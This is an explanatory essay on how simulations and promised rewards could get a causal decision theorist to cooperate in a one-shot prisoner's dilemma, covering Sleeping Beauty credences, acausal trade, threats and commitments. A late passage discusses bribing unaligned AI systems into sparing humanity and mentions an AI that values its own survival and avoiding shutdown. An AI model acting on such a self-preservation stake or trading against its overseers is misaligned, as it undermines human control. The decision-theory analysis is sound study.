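# Bribing a causal decision theorist with simulations: when a promised reward secures cooperation

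## Causal decision theory, the prisoner's dilemma and trade without contact

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose, once only, whether to cooperate or defect, and both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. An agent that follows CDT defects because its choice cannot affect the other player's. A simulation bribe is a way to get such an agent to cooperate without asking it to give up CDT.

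Suppose that a player of this kind, just before it chooses, learns that somebody with a great deal of computing power has been running simulations of it. Each simulated player sees and remembers exactly what the original does, reasons in the same way and faces the same dilemma, so the player cannot tell whether it is the original. Whoever runs the simulations pays the simulated players that cooperate. Cooperating therefore causes a payment if the player is a simulation, but only leaves it worse off if it is the original. Whether it should cooperate now depends on the size of the payment and how likely it thinks it is to be a simulation, so the old argument for defecting no longer settles the matter.

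The briber is the party that runs the simulations and provides the reward, and the target is the player whose cooperation the briber wants. The letter q stands for the target's credence (subjective probability), when it chooses, that it is one of the simulations.

### The formula and the payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He wrongly treats the result as fixed, when studying would change his chance of passing. A sound decision rule therefore has to distinguish what an act can influence from what it cannot.

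The philosopher David Lewis did this in 1981 with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K & A)

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, P(K) is the agent's probability that K is true, and U(K & A) is the value of doing A if K is true. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, since nothing the agent does can alter which hypothesis holds.

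Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A. An act's value therefore depends on everything the act is evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, summarize EDT as choosing the act that would be the best news to hear one had taken.

One set of payoffs is enough to follow the argument about bribes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses it for a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

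| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 0 if the other defects). A player also gets 3 more when the other cooperates, whatever it does itself (3 instead of 0 if it cooperates, 5 instead of 2 if it defects). Cooperating therefore means, in effect, giving up 2 so that the other player gets 3 more.

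A causal decision theorist considers two dependency hypotheses, that the other player will cooperate whatever the theorist does and that the other player will defect regardless. If the theorist assigns probability p to the first, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Defecting is therefore worth 2 more than cooperating, however likely the theorist thinks the other player is to cooperate.

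That holds even if the two players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Each player's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating, but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the act "auspicious but not efficacious". An evidential decision theorist who is certain that the twins will match cooperates, because mutual cooperation is worth 3 to it and mutual defection 2. If it instead believes they will match with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting 5 − 3r, so it cooperates when r is above 5/6.

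In Yudkowsky and Soares' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, twins who both cooperate get $1,000,000 each and twins who both defect get $1,000 each. Defecting earns either twin an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get $1,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal decision theory (CDT) and propose a rival theory, in which an agent chooses the output of the decision procedure it shares with its twin. Defenders of CDT can answer that each twin, given what the other in fact did, would have received $1,000 less by cooperating. The simulation bribe does not depend on who is right, because it is meant for an agent that already follows CDT and intends to keep doing so.

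### Trade without contact

The same dilemma gave rise to the idea of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot affect each other. Each party acts on a prediction of what the other would do. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* rightly calls it a speculative form of cooperation, since the examples are all thought experiments.

LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on a discussion site about rationality, traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for the way similar reasoners might converge on cooperating. Hofstadter imagined twenty strangers who may each ask for a billion-dollar prize, which is awarded only if exactly one of them asks. A player who considers only the effects of its own choice has nothing to lose by asking, so twenty such players all ask and nobody wins. If each player instead assumes that the others will reason as it does, the best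 plan is for each to ask with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one asks.

Gary Drescher later developed the idea for identical or similar agents, each of which can infer from its own choice, or even its own source code, what the other will probably do. Acausal trade does not require this similarity. The two parties may want quite different things, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, as long as each assigns that some probability.

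In LessWrong's toy case, one agent mostly values time and another mostly values space. Either may land in a world that has plenty of what the other wants but little of what it wants itself. If each uses such a world for the other's benefit, both do better on average than if each used it for itself. The agents have no contact, and no reputation, retaliation or outside enforcer holds them to the bargain. Each is supposed to keep its side because the other can predict it well enough to withhold cooperation from a cheat. They don't trade if either predicts badly or has too little to offer the other.

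One objection is that an agent could back out at the last moment, once the other has committed itself. The reply on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this too. This will satisfy an agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, but it gives a causal decision theorist little reason to cooperate. A causal decision theorist would not start such a trade anyway, because keeping its half of the bargain does not cause it to receive anything in return.

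LessWrong lists simulation as one way an agent might predict another, and the bribe also uses the simulation to pay the simulated agent. From the outside, this still resembles acausal trade, since the original target cooperates in one place, the payment arrives in another, and the two parties never meet. But the target uses ordinary causal reasoning. It only has to believe that it may be in the simulation, where the payment arrives. It need not believe that its choice is evidence about anyone else's, or that it can influence its copies.

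Lewis's formula can already represent the target's uncertainty about whether it is a simulation. The target gives weight 1 − q to the dependency hypothesis "I am the original, and nothing I do will bring a payment" and weight q to "I am a simulation, and cooperating will bring a payment." Cooper and colleagues point out that, on this view, an agent influences either its physical act or the simulated one, never both. This distinguishes the bribe from Yudkowsky and Soares' proposal, on which a single choice determines what every copy does.

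### Beliefs about one's own location

The number q describes a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who or where one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* introduces the idea with a story by John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can learn everything in both books and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in the building described. Similarly, the target of a bribe may know exactly how many simulations there are and how the briber treats them, and still not know which of the players it is.

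Philosophers have argued about how to assign such probabilities mainly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the version given in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000), researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes you forget that you woke. When you wake up, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

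One answer is 1/2, because you knew that the coin was fair and that you would wake at least once, and you have learned nothing since. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 as the probability of heads without relying on long-run frequencies. You might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally probable. The researchers could also wake you on Monday first and toss the coin only afterwards, which should make no difference to what you believe on waking. If you then learned that it was Monday, you would be waiting for the toss of a fair coin, so your probability for heads should be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday,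 which means all three situations are equally probable and each gets 1/3. Elga admits that the result is odd, since a perfectly rational person moves from 1/2 to 1/3 without new information or any lapse of reasoning.

The two answers generalise into two rules. Thirding weights each possible world by the number of instances of the agent it contains; halfing does not. Both rules then divide each world's credence evenly among its instances. Cooper and colleagues apply them to a coin toss in which somebody simulates the agent once if the coin lands tails and not at all if it lands heads. Under halfing, the tails world keeps its probability of 1/2, which the original and the simulation share equally, so q, the probability of being the simulation, is 1/4. Under thirding, the agent is equally likely to be the original in the heads world, the original in the tails world or the simulation, so q is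 1/3.

With one simulation the difference is small, but if tails means 98 simulations, thirding gives a q of 0.98 and halfing gives just under 0.5. In general, if the target gives probability s to there being any simulations, and there would be n of them, q is sn/(sn + 1) under thirding and sn/(n + 1) under halfing. This means q can never exceed s under halfing, but can come as close to 1 as the briber likes under thirding, provided that the target believes in a large enough n.

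A briber can therefore compensate for a thirder's scepticism by running more simulations, but this barely helps against a sceptical halfer. If the target is certain that the simulations exist, both formulas reduce to n/(n + 1) and the dispute makes no difference. The dispute is still open. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, describes opinion as split between the two camps, argues that both are mistaken, and proposes a hybrid view.

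### Bribes and threats

Someone who runs simulations could also punish the ones that defect. Whether this differs in kind from rewarding cooperation depends on the baseline. On the usual definitions, given in Kiener's *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the discussion, recognized that there is more than one possible baseline. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer relative to what normally happens but a threat relative to what morality requires.

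Harry Frankfurt chose another baseline, which *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his view, calls the subtraction baseline. It is the position the recipient would have been in had the proposer never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they had come to expect, but he does not threaten them, because without him they would not have had the goods at all. Frankfurt adds that withholding a benefit can amount to a threat when the recipient depends on the proposer for something essential and the proposer demands an improper price for it.

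For simulations, the natural baseline is the subtraction baseline, on which a bribe leaves the target better off than if the briber did not exist and a threat leaves it worse off. Suppose that without a briber the target would have ended up with 2, the payoff for mutual defection. A briber might let simulated defectors keep 2 and give cooperators 12. A threatener might give cooperators 2 and reduce defectors to −8. In both cases a simulated player ends up 10 better off by cooperating than by defecting. For a given q, the formula therefore gives cooperating the same advantage in both, and a causal decision theorist choosing on the spot has no reason to treat them differently.

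It does have a reason to care which of the two it is likely to meet. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion partly by what happens to a victim who resists. If the extorter carries out the threat, the victim ends up worse off than in the default outcome, and would much have preferred that the extorter could make no credible threats. Carrying out the threat also leaves the extorter worse off than the default, so the extorter gains only if the victim gives in. An agent that could settle its responses in advance and make them known would therefore have reason to accept bribes and refuse threats. According to the post, telling the two apart is harder in practice because the parties to a real dispute seldom agree on the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be the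 right of any country to station missiles with its allies.

Simulation also makes it harder to compare the target's welfare with and without the briber. The simulated target would not exist without the briber, so it has no baseline welfare for the comparison. The original would exist either way, but it loses something by cooperating and never receives the reward. The comparison makes more sense for a target that does not yet know whether it is the original or the simulation and counts the prospects of both. It is simplest for a target that cares about the state of the world as a whole and not about what happens to itself, since such a target can ask whether the world, including the simulations, is better by its own values with the briber in it.

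## The basic bribe: paying simulations that cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The briber here is the other player in the dilemma, with the payoffs given above. It runs n simulations of the target, none of which can tell whether it is a simulation or the original, and pays r to each one that cooperates. The target is certain that the simulations exist and that the briber will pay. It thinks it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 instances, and it values a unit of payoff equally whether a simulation or the original receives it. The thresholds below follow arithmetically from these assumptions and do not come from a published model.

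### What the reward must be worth

If the target is the original, cooperating costs it 2, whichever move the briber makes. If it is a simulation, cooperating brings it r. With q as its credence of being simulated,

EU(cooperate) − EU(defect) = q · r − (1 − q) · 2

so the target cooperates when q · r > (1 − q) · 2. The briber's own move drops out because it adds the same amount to both options.

A target that thinks it is as likely to be a simulation as the original will cooperate only if the reward is more than 2. If its q is 0.9, a little over 0.22 is enough, because it thinks it is nine times as likely to be collecting the reward as losing by cooperating.

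With n simulations, q is n/(n + 1) and 1 − q is 1/(n + 1). The denominators cancel, which leaves

n · r > 2

| Simulations (n) | Credence of being simulated (q) | Each reward must exceed | All rewards together must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 |

Running more simulations reduces the reward needed for each one, but not the total. Each extra simulation makes the target more confident that it is eligible for a reward, but also adds another simulation to reward.

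The reward r is how much more a simulated cooperator gets than a simulated defector. If the briber lets simulated defectors keep the 2 they would get from mutual defection, it must give cooperators 2 + r. With nine simulations, that raises the total payment from just over 2 to just over 20, so a briber that wants to save money gives simulated defectors nothing.

### What the briber can afford

The briber gains 3 if the target cooperates, whichever move the briber makes. If simulation is free and each unit the target receives costs the briber one unit, any total payment between 2 and 3 leaves both better off. At 2.5, for example, the briber gains 0.5, and the target's instances together also gain 0.5.

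The original, however, always loses 2 by cooperating and gets none of the reward, which the simulations share. The briber doesn't need to cooperate in this form of the offer, and if it defects, the original gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have received from mutual defection. The target accepts because it doesn't know that it is the original.

When simulations cost something to run, the briber does better with fewer of them. If each costs the briber 0.1, one simulation leaves nearly 0.9 of the gain to divide, five leave 0.5 and ten leave nothing. A briber whose target has no doubts should therefore run only one, unless there is a limit on how much it can give each simulation. For instance, if no simulation can get more than 0.5 worth of benefit, the briber needs at least five.

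The range of possible bribes also depends on how much the briber must give up to produce what the target wants. If the briber gives up k units of value to provide the target with one unit, the bribe requires giving up a little over 2k units, and it is worth offering when k is below 1.5.

### When the simulations may not exist

Now suppose the briber runs the n simulations with probability s and otherwise runs none. The target knows s but not whether the simulations are run, so the reward needed to secure its cooperation depends on whether it is a thirder or a halfer.

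With the thirder's q of sn/(sn + 1), the condition for cooperating becomes

s · n · r > 2

With the halfer's q of sn/(n + 1), it becomes

s · n · r > 2(n + 1 − sn)

The thirder and the halfer can require very different rewards. With a one-in-ten chance of nine simulations, the thirder's q is about 0.47 and r must exceed about 2.2, while the halfer's q is 0.09 and r must exceed about 20.2. Adding simulations at the same odds does little to reduce the reward the halfer requires, because the reward per simulation must exceed 18 + 20/n, which is above 18 for any number of simulations n.

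An agent that could fix its policy in advance would use the same condition as the thirder. With a policy of cooperating, the original agent loses 2 in every case, and with probability s the policy also earns r for each of n simulations. Cooperating is better on average when s · n · r is greater than 2.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that this agreement holds in all of what he calls additive games. In these games, each choice adds its own amount to the total payoff, regardless of what the agent does at its other awakenings, and changes neither the number of awakenings nor what the agent knows at them. A causal decision theorist who is a thirder always maximises its expected total payoff in such games, but one who is a halfer sometimes does not.

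His counterexample uses the Sleeping Beauty set-up. At each awakening the subject chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails; otherwise they pay nothing. A halfer thinks heads and tails are equally likely, expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, and chooses Left. But over the whole experiment, always choosing Left earns 1.5 on average, while always choosing Right earns 2, because the subject collects twice on tails.

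The basic bribe is additive, so a halfer can make the same mistake with it. Suppose the briber offers r = 10 in the case with a one-in-ten chance of nine simulations. The policy of cooperating gains 9 on average and loses 2, but the halfer refuses because it calculates an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 1.82. Conitzer does not think results like this settle the dispute about self-locating belief. A halfer can reply that, once awake, it should act on the beliefs it has, even if an earlier plan would have earned more.

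Halfing also affects whether the bribe is worthwhile for the briber. The lottery often leaves the briber with nothing to pay, so it cares about the expected payment, s · n · r. To win over a thirder, this still only has to exceed 2. To win over a halfer, it has to exceed 2 + 2n(1 − s). In the example that is 18.2, far more than the 3 the briber gains from cooperation. Each extra simulation raises this minimum, so the briber does best with a halfer by running just one. Even then, no reward is acceptable to both unless s is above one half.

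All of this assumes that the briber really holds a lottery. If it is certain to run the simulations and the target merely doubts it, the briber pays every time and has to pay more to make up for the doubt. A thirder who gives the simulations a probability of s then wants a total of more than 2/s, which is 20 when s is 0.1. Running more simulations would push its q towards 1 but leave the total at 20. The briber can keep the total under 3 only if the target gives the simulations a probability above two thirds. Persuading the target that the simulations exist therefore helps the briber much more than running more of them.

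### One prize for all the simulations

So far each simulation has earned its own reward. A briber might instead offer a single prize R that every instance of the target would value, on condition that all n simulations cooperate.

Suppose the target expects its other instances to cooperate. If it is a simulation, it would lose the whole prize by defecting, so it weighs R with probability n/(n + 1) against 2 with probability 1/(n + 1). It cooperates when n · R is greater than 2. With nine simulations, a prize of 0.23 is enough. Here, adding simulations does reduce the prize needed, because each one reasons as if the prize depended on it alone. The original gives up 2 to get 0.23, which no agent that could fix its policy in advance would do.

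The bribe can also fail if the target expects its other instances to defect, because it then can't win the prize by cooperating and so defects too. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and causal decision theory alone does not choose between them. Both policies are what *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls CDT equilibria, meaning that the agent cannot gain by changing what it does at one decision point while keeping to the policy at all the others. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein that the best policy in advance is always among those a causal thirder can settle on. Here that policy is to defect, but the agent can also settle on cooperating, which is worse for it.

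Conitzer describes a similar trap in which the number of instances is known. A subject wakes three times, with no memory of the other awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if she does so twice and $100 if she does so three times. Whether she expects to press Left on both other occasions or Right on both, pressing Right now gains her $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200. This happens because the value of each choice depends on the others, not because of her self-locating beliefs, since nobody disputes what she should believe about which day it is. Rewarding each simulation separately removes that dependence between choices.

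### Copying the simulation's move

The briber can also make the offer without a separate reward. It simulates the target once, then copies the simulation's move in the real dilemma.

If the target is the simulation, cooperating makes the briber cooperate, which is worth 3 to the original. If the target is the original, cooperating costs 2 as before. The target therefore cooperates when

3q > 2(1 − q)

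or when q is above 0.4. A single simulation that is certain to exist gives a q of 0.5, which is enough. Cooperating then comes out ahead by 1.5 − 1, or 0.5.

This is in effect the first offer with one simulation and r fixed at 3, except that the briber delivers the reward by cooperating, which lowers its own payoff by only 2. The original's cooperation raises the briber's payoff by 3, so the briber comes out 1 ahead. Both players end up with 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of 2. The briber would do even better by defecting after it sees the simulation cooperate, so the target also needs some reason to think the briber won't do that.

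Running more simulations doesn't help the briber here. If it runs n of them and copies one picked at random, each has only a 1/n chance of deciding the briber's move. This smaller chance of making a difference cancels out the extra credence of being simulated, so the comparison is again between 3 and 2. If the briber cooperates only when all n simulations do, the shared-prize problem arises again.

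Doubt about whether the simulation exists has more effect. Suppose the target assigns probability s to the briber having run the simulation, and expects the briber to defect otherwise. A thirder cooperates if s is above two thirds, which is again the policy it would have chosen in advance. A halfer, whose q is s/2, cooperates only if s is above 0.8.

The two offers also differ in when the simulation must take place. The briber must finish the simulation before the real dilemma if it is going to copy a move, but can wait until afterwards if it is going to pay a reward, since nothing in the real dilemma depends on what the simulations do. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a puzzle about an agent and its simulated copies, includes the question of what would change if the simulation happened only a year later. The delay makes no difference to the target of a bribe, as long as a later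 simulation sees the same calendar date and cannot otherwise tell that a year has passed.

Unlike the reward, however, copying works only if the simulated target cares about the original's payoff, because the benefit of its cooperation goes to the original and not to itself. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student who applies the same reasoning to agents facing a reliable predictor, makes this assumption explicitly. The post acknowledges that the theory may fail here, but argues that anyone designing an agent to maximise utility would want it to behave this way.

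A designer may well want this, but that doesn't show that a given agent has such a goal. If the target cares only about the instance that is choosing, the 3 in the formula becomes 0. Cooperating then gains nothing if the target is simulated and loses 2 if it is real, so the target defects unless it is certain that it is simulated.

### What makes the reward causal

The simulated choice has ordinary causal effects. When the simulation cooperates, the briber observes this and then pays or cooperates in turn.

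The original and the simulation can be treated as two agents. The simulation chooses before the predictor acts and the original chooses afterwards, so only the simulation's choice affects what the predictor does. This was the reply to some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, who suspected that its argument relied on backward causation from the original's choice to the earlier prediction.

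Unusually, the agent doesn't know which of the two it is. One commenter compared this with someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. This kind of uncertainty doesn't stop anyone from working out the effects of their actions. The comparison is good, though most people could eventually look up their family tree, while the target has to choose without finding out.

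Writers on the subject still often call such an arrangement acausal trade. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes rewarding simulated AI systems for sparing humanity and says this is basically what people mean by the term. In the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, one participant also counts "sim-based trade" with causal decision theorists as a form of acausal trade.

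The label fits the outcome but is misleading about the target's reasons. If the target learned that it was the original, q would fall to 0 and no reward, however large, could get it to cooperate. A party to an acausal trade keeps its half of the bargain even though it knows which side it is on. It might also deal with someone who had predicted its choice by studying its source code without running it. Such a prediction isn't enough for the simulation bribe, because the target must think it could be an instance whose choice brings the reward.

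### How the target's goals change the price

The condition n · r > 2 measures both the reward and the loss from cooperating by their value to the target. The resources the briber needs to provide that reward depend on what the target wants.

A selfish target cares only about what happens to the instance that is now choosing. The briber can reward it inside the simulation, before the simulation ends, with pleasant experiences or by letting it keep running after the dilemma is over. The briber may have to give up very little. If it gives up 0.1 for each unit of value to the target, it gives up a little over 0.2 in total for cooperation worth 3. Copying the simulation's move would be useless as a reward, since a selfish simulation gains nothing when the original does better.

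*Simulation argument meets decision theory* includes a version in which each agent cares only about the money it receives itself. The original gets $10 for pressing a button marked "sim" and $9 for not pressing it, while each simulated copy gets $2 for pressing and $1 for not pressing. Every instance gains $1 by pressing, so a selfish agent can decide without estimating how likely it is to be simulated. The simulation bribe does require that estimate, because the original loses by taking the action that simulations are paid for.

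A world-directed target cares about the state of the world as a whole, so most of what a briber could provide inside a simulation is worthless to it. Matolcsi's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Simulated paperclips would not count, so he proposes to give it planets in the real universe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the briber would have to hand over more than 2 units' worth of resources in base reality, the world that is not simulated. Copying works well with such a target because, when the briber cooperates, the original receives the reward and can use it for the goal it shares with its copy.

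Some world-directed targets need no bribe. One that valued the briber's gains as much as its own would already cooperate, since cooperating lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the briber's by 3. The bribe is for a target whose goal doesn't benefit from the briber's gains.

Goals also affect how the target counts payments to its other instances. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) finds that agents facing the same self-locating problem should act on different odds depending on their preferences. Agents whose goals make no reference to themselves should act on a thirder's odds, as should those that care about the total welfare of all their copies. Selfish agents should also act on a thirder's odds if their selfishness is "physical", but on a halfer's odds if it is "psychological". The results for selfish agents are less well supported than the others because the paper uses an extra principle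 to derive them.

This puts the halfer's price of 20.2 in a better light. Suppose an agent plans in advance but expects to find itself as just one of the instances, with an equal chance of being each. It should then count the average payoff per instance, not the total. With a one-in-ten chance of nine simulations, the average in the simulated case is (9r − 2)/10, and in the other case the agent simply loses 2. Cooperating is worthwhile when

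0.1 · (9r − 2)/10 > 0.9 · 2

which again gives an r above about 20.2. So a high price may reflect what the agent cares about and not a mistake about probability. A world-directed target has no such excuse, because every payment in base reality advances its goal, whichever instance earned it.

The 2 in the formula can vary too. It is the value to the target of what the original gives up by cooperating, and it could be far smaller for an agent with limited wants. Matolcsi points out that an AI which cares only about its own survival, or about completing some large but finite task, would place little value on one planet but would care a lot about not being shut down in a simulation. If such a target loses 0.05 by cooperating instead of 2, the rewards only have to be worth more than 0.05 to it in total.

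The briber may not know which kind of target it has, but it can find out by watching the simulations. Matolcsi relies on this when he suggests that the simulators ask more of an AI if they notice that its goals are limited. The target in base reality then has to work out what a simulator would ask of an agent with goals like its own, and what reward the simulator would give.

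## Would a causal decision theorist offer the bribe, and what can be verified?

The basic bribe works because the target trusts the briber to pay. If the briber also follows CDT, it is hard to see why the target should trust it.

Suppose the briber promises its simulations a total of 2.5, and the original cooperates, which gains the briber 3. If the briber then runs the simulations and rewards them, it loses 2.5 and gains nothing, because the original has already moved. A causal decision theorist therefore keeps the 2.5. A target that knows how the briber decides can predict this, so it defects. Both players end up with 2, which is 0.5 less than each would have had if the bribe had worked.

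Running the simulations and rewarding simulated cooperators before the original moves doesn't help, because the original doesn't see this happen. The briber can therefore skip the reward without affecting the original's choice. Copying the simulation's move has the same weakness, because the briber does better by defecting when the time comes.

People who deal with each other repeatedly keep promises partly to protect their reputations. If a briber makes 0.5 on each deal, paying out 2.5 now is worthwhile only if more than five later deals depend on its record. Such a record is hard to build, since outsiders can't easily check what a briber paid inside a private simulation.

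### Commitments that reach the target

CDT recommends that the briber commit to paying before the target chooses. The briber might deposit 2.5 with a trustee who will run the simulations, reward those that cooperate and return anything left over. Or it might agree to forfeit more than 2.5 if it doesn't pay. If the target sees the commitment and cooperates, the briber comes out 0.5 ahead, whereas without a commitment it gains nothing.

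The bribe can work only if the target hears of the deposit. Otherwise, accurate simulations of the target won't have heard of it either, so none of them cooperates and the trustee returns the money. If v is the probability that the target hears of the deposit and c is the cost of arranging the commitment, the briber expects to gain 0.5v and spend c. When the target can't be contacted, v is 0, so even a very cheap commitment is a waste.

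A causal decision theorist can accept a simulation bribe but doesn't initiate acausal trade. The target may be in a simulation, where cooperating causes a reward. A briber that knows it is in base reality and cannot communicate with the target has no similar chance of causing a benefit to itself by giving the reward. The target might still believe that someone is rewarding simulated cooperators, and therefore cooperate, but the briber benefits from that belief just as much if it gives no reward.

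One participant in the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* notes that an acausal trade requires one party's expectation of what the other will do to depend somehow on what the other actually does. A causal decision theorist considers this dependence only if its own act would cause it.

News can reach distant targets if the briber starts early enough. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes simulated tests that reward powerful agents for protecting weaker ones. It argues that most causal decision theorists who seem about to decide the fate of their universe would do better to be kind, since they may well be in such a test. It adds that the evidence for this would grow if more people talked about the tests and intended to run them one day. What these people write can causally influence any target that later reads it. But talk is a weak commitment, because by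 the time anyone can run the tests, the agents they were meant to influence may already have chosen, and giving the reward will again seem to use up resources for no benefit.

### Agents that modify themselves

An agent can also commit itself by changing how it will decide. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes when a causal decision theorist would want to do this. In its example, twenty players each choose between giving every other player $2,000 and taking $5,000 for themselves. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tells you that you will play tomorrow against nineteen copies of yourself, which it will make tonight. It leaves you a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis.

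Suppose you follow CDT and don't care how much money the copies get. If you do nothing, all twenty players will defect tomorrow, because none of them will be able to influence the others, and you will get $5,000. But the copies don't exist yet, so any change you make to yourself today will carry over to them. If you hypnotise yourself into cooperating, you will cause all twenty players to cooperate and get $38,000.

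Instead of preparing for each such situation, an agent that expects many of them could adopt a general rule of doing whatever it would have committed itself to today. The rule only covers copies and predictions that derive from the agent after it has adopted the rule. Oesterheld shows this with counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. A causal decision theorist would commit to paying if Omega will base its prediction on the agent's future self, but not if Omega made its model of the agent yesterday, because nothing the agent does now can change that model. Oesterheld thinks one should commit in both cases, which is part of why he rejects causal decision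 theory.

The briber's position is similar. Suppose the target, or an inspector the target trusts, will examine the briber tomorrow to see whether it is the kind of agent that delivers promised rewards. A briber that follows CDT would make itself that kind of agent tonight. It would gain nothing by doing so if the target decided last week, or if the target is in a distant civilisation and has to guess what other agents are like from general reasoning.

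Oesterheld therefore concludes that causal decision theorists wouldn't commit to full cooperation with agents in parts of the universe they can't affect. He allows for a weaker version of this commitment under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches. An agent would then keep acquiring near-copies, and a commitment made now would carry over to the later ones. He also notes that someone who favors CDT but isn't certain of it might give some weight to what rival theories recommend. That may be sensible as a hedge against CDT being wrong, but the reason for it doesn't come from CDT.

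### How much trust the deal needs

Few commitments are completely convincing. Let d be the probability the target assigns to the briber paying a simulation that cooperates. A target that is certain the simulations exist now cooperates when

n · d · r > 2

so the rewards together must exceed 2/d. (This threshold and those below again follow from the payoffs, not from a published model.)

| Target's trust (d) | All rewards together must exceed | Left for the briber, at most |
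|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 |

A briber that really will pay has to compensate the target for doubting that it will. The briber gains only 3 from the target's cooperation, so a deal is possible only if d is above 2/3. If running one simulation reduces the briber's payoff by 0.1, d has to be above about 0.69.

Offering more can also make the target more suspicious, because a briber that has promised 2.8 saves more by breaking its word than one that has promised 2.1. A penalty large enough to make the briber keep the smaller promise may not be enough for the larger one, so the briber gains more from strengthening its commitment than from raising its offer.

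Doubt about payment compounds doubt about whether the simulations exist. If a thirder gives the simulations a 0.8 probability of existing, and the briber a 0.8 probability of paying if they do, the reward has a probability of 0.64, which is slightly too low for a deal.

Doubt about payment alone affects thirders and halfers equally, because whether the briber pays doesn't change how many instances of the target face the choice. But a causal decision theorist that isn't going to pay has no reason to run the simulations, so a target that distrusts such a briber should also doubt that there are any. This further doubt raises the level of trust a halfer needs, but not the level a thirder needs. Even with a single simulation, a halfer won't accept the bribe unless it assigns a probability above 0.8 to the briber paying.

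### Proof of commitment, payment and conduct

It seems natural that verification should help the parties trust each other. With a simulation bribe, it matters a great deal what they verify.

Proof of the briber's commitment helps as long as the simulations see the same proof as the original. If the trustee sends a certificate only to the original, the recipient knows it is the original and defects. If only the simulations have certificates, the original can tell that it is the original because it doesn't have one. The briber therefore has to reproduce the certificate in every simulation. This is easier if it runs the simulations afterwards, when it has a record of what the original saw.

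Whoever runs a simulation controls everything in it, including any certificate the target sees, but the target has to worry about forgery only if it is in a simulation that doesn't correspond to anything in base reality. If the target is the original, the certificate is genuine and the trustee will reward the simulations. If the target is one of those simulations, its certificate is a copy of the genuine one, and the trustee will reward it too. A briber would waste money by showing a forgery in a simulation with no counterpart in base reality, because the forgery couldn't influence an original that never saw anything like it. Somebody who runs simulations for other reasons might still do this, and the target should lower d to allow for it.

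If the briber can prove to the original that it will be paid for cooperating, no simulations are needed. The briber offers more than 2, gains 3 and keeps the difference. This is an ordinary contract, which the target can accept knowing that it is the original. It also leaves the original better off, which the simulation bribe never does. Someone still has to make the briber keep its promise, and the briber has to be able to see what the original did. The simulation bribe is therefore mainly useful when the briber can't get a payment to the original, or when it can reward a simulation with far fewer resources, as with a selfish target that wants only pleasant experiences.

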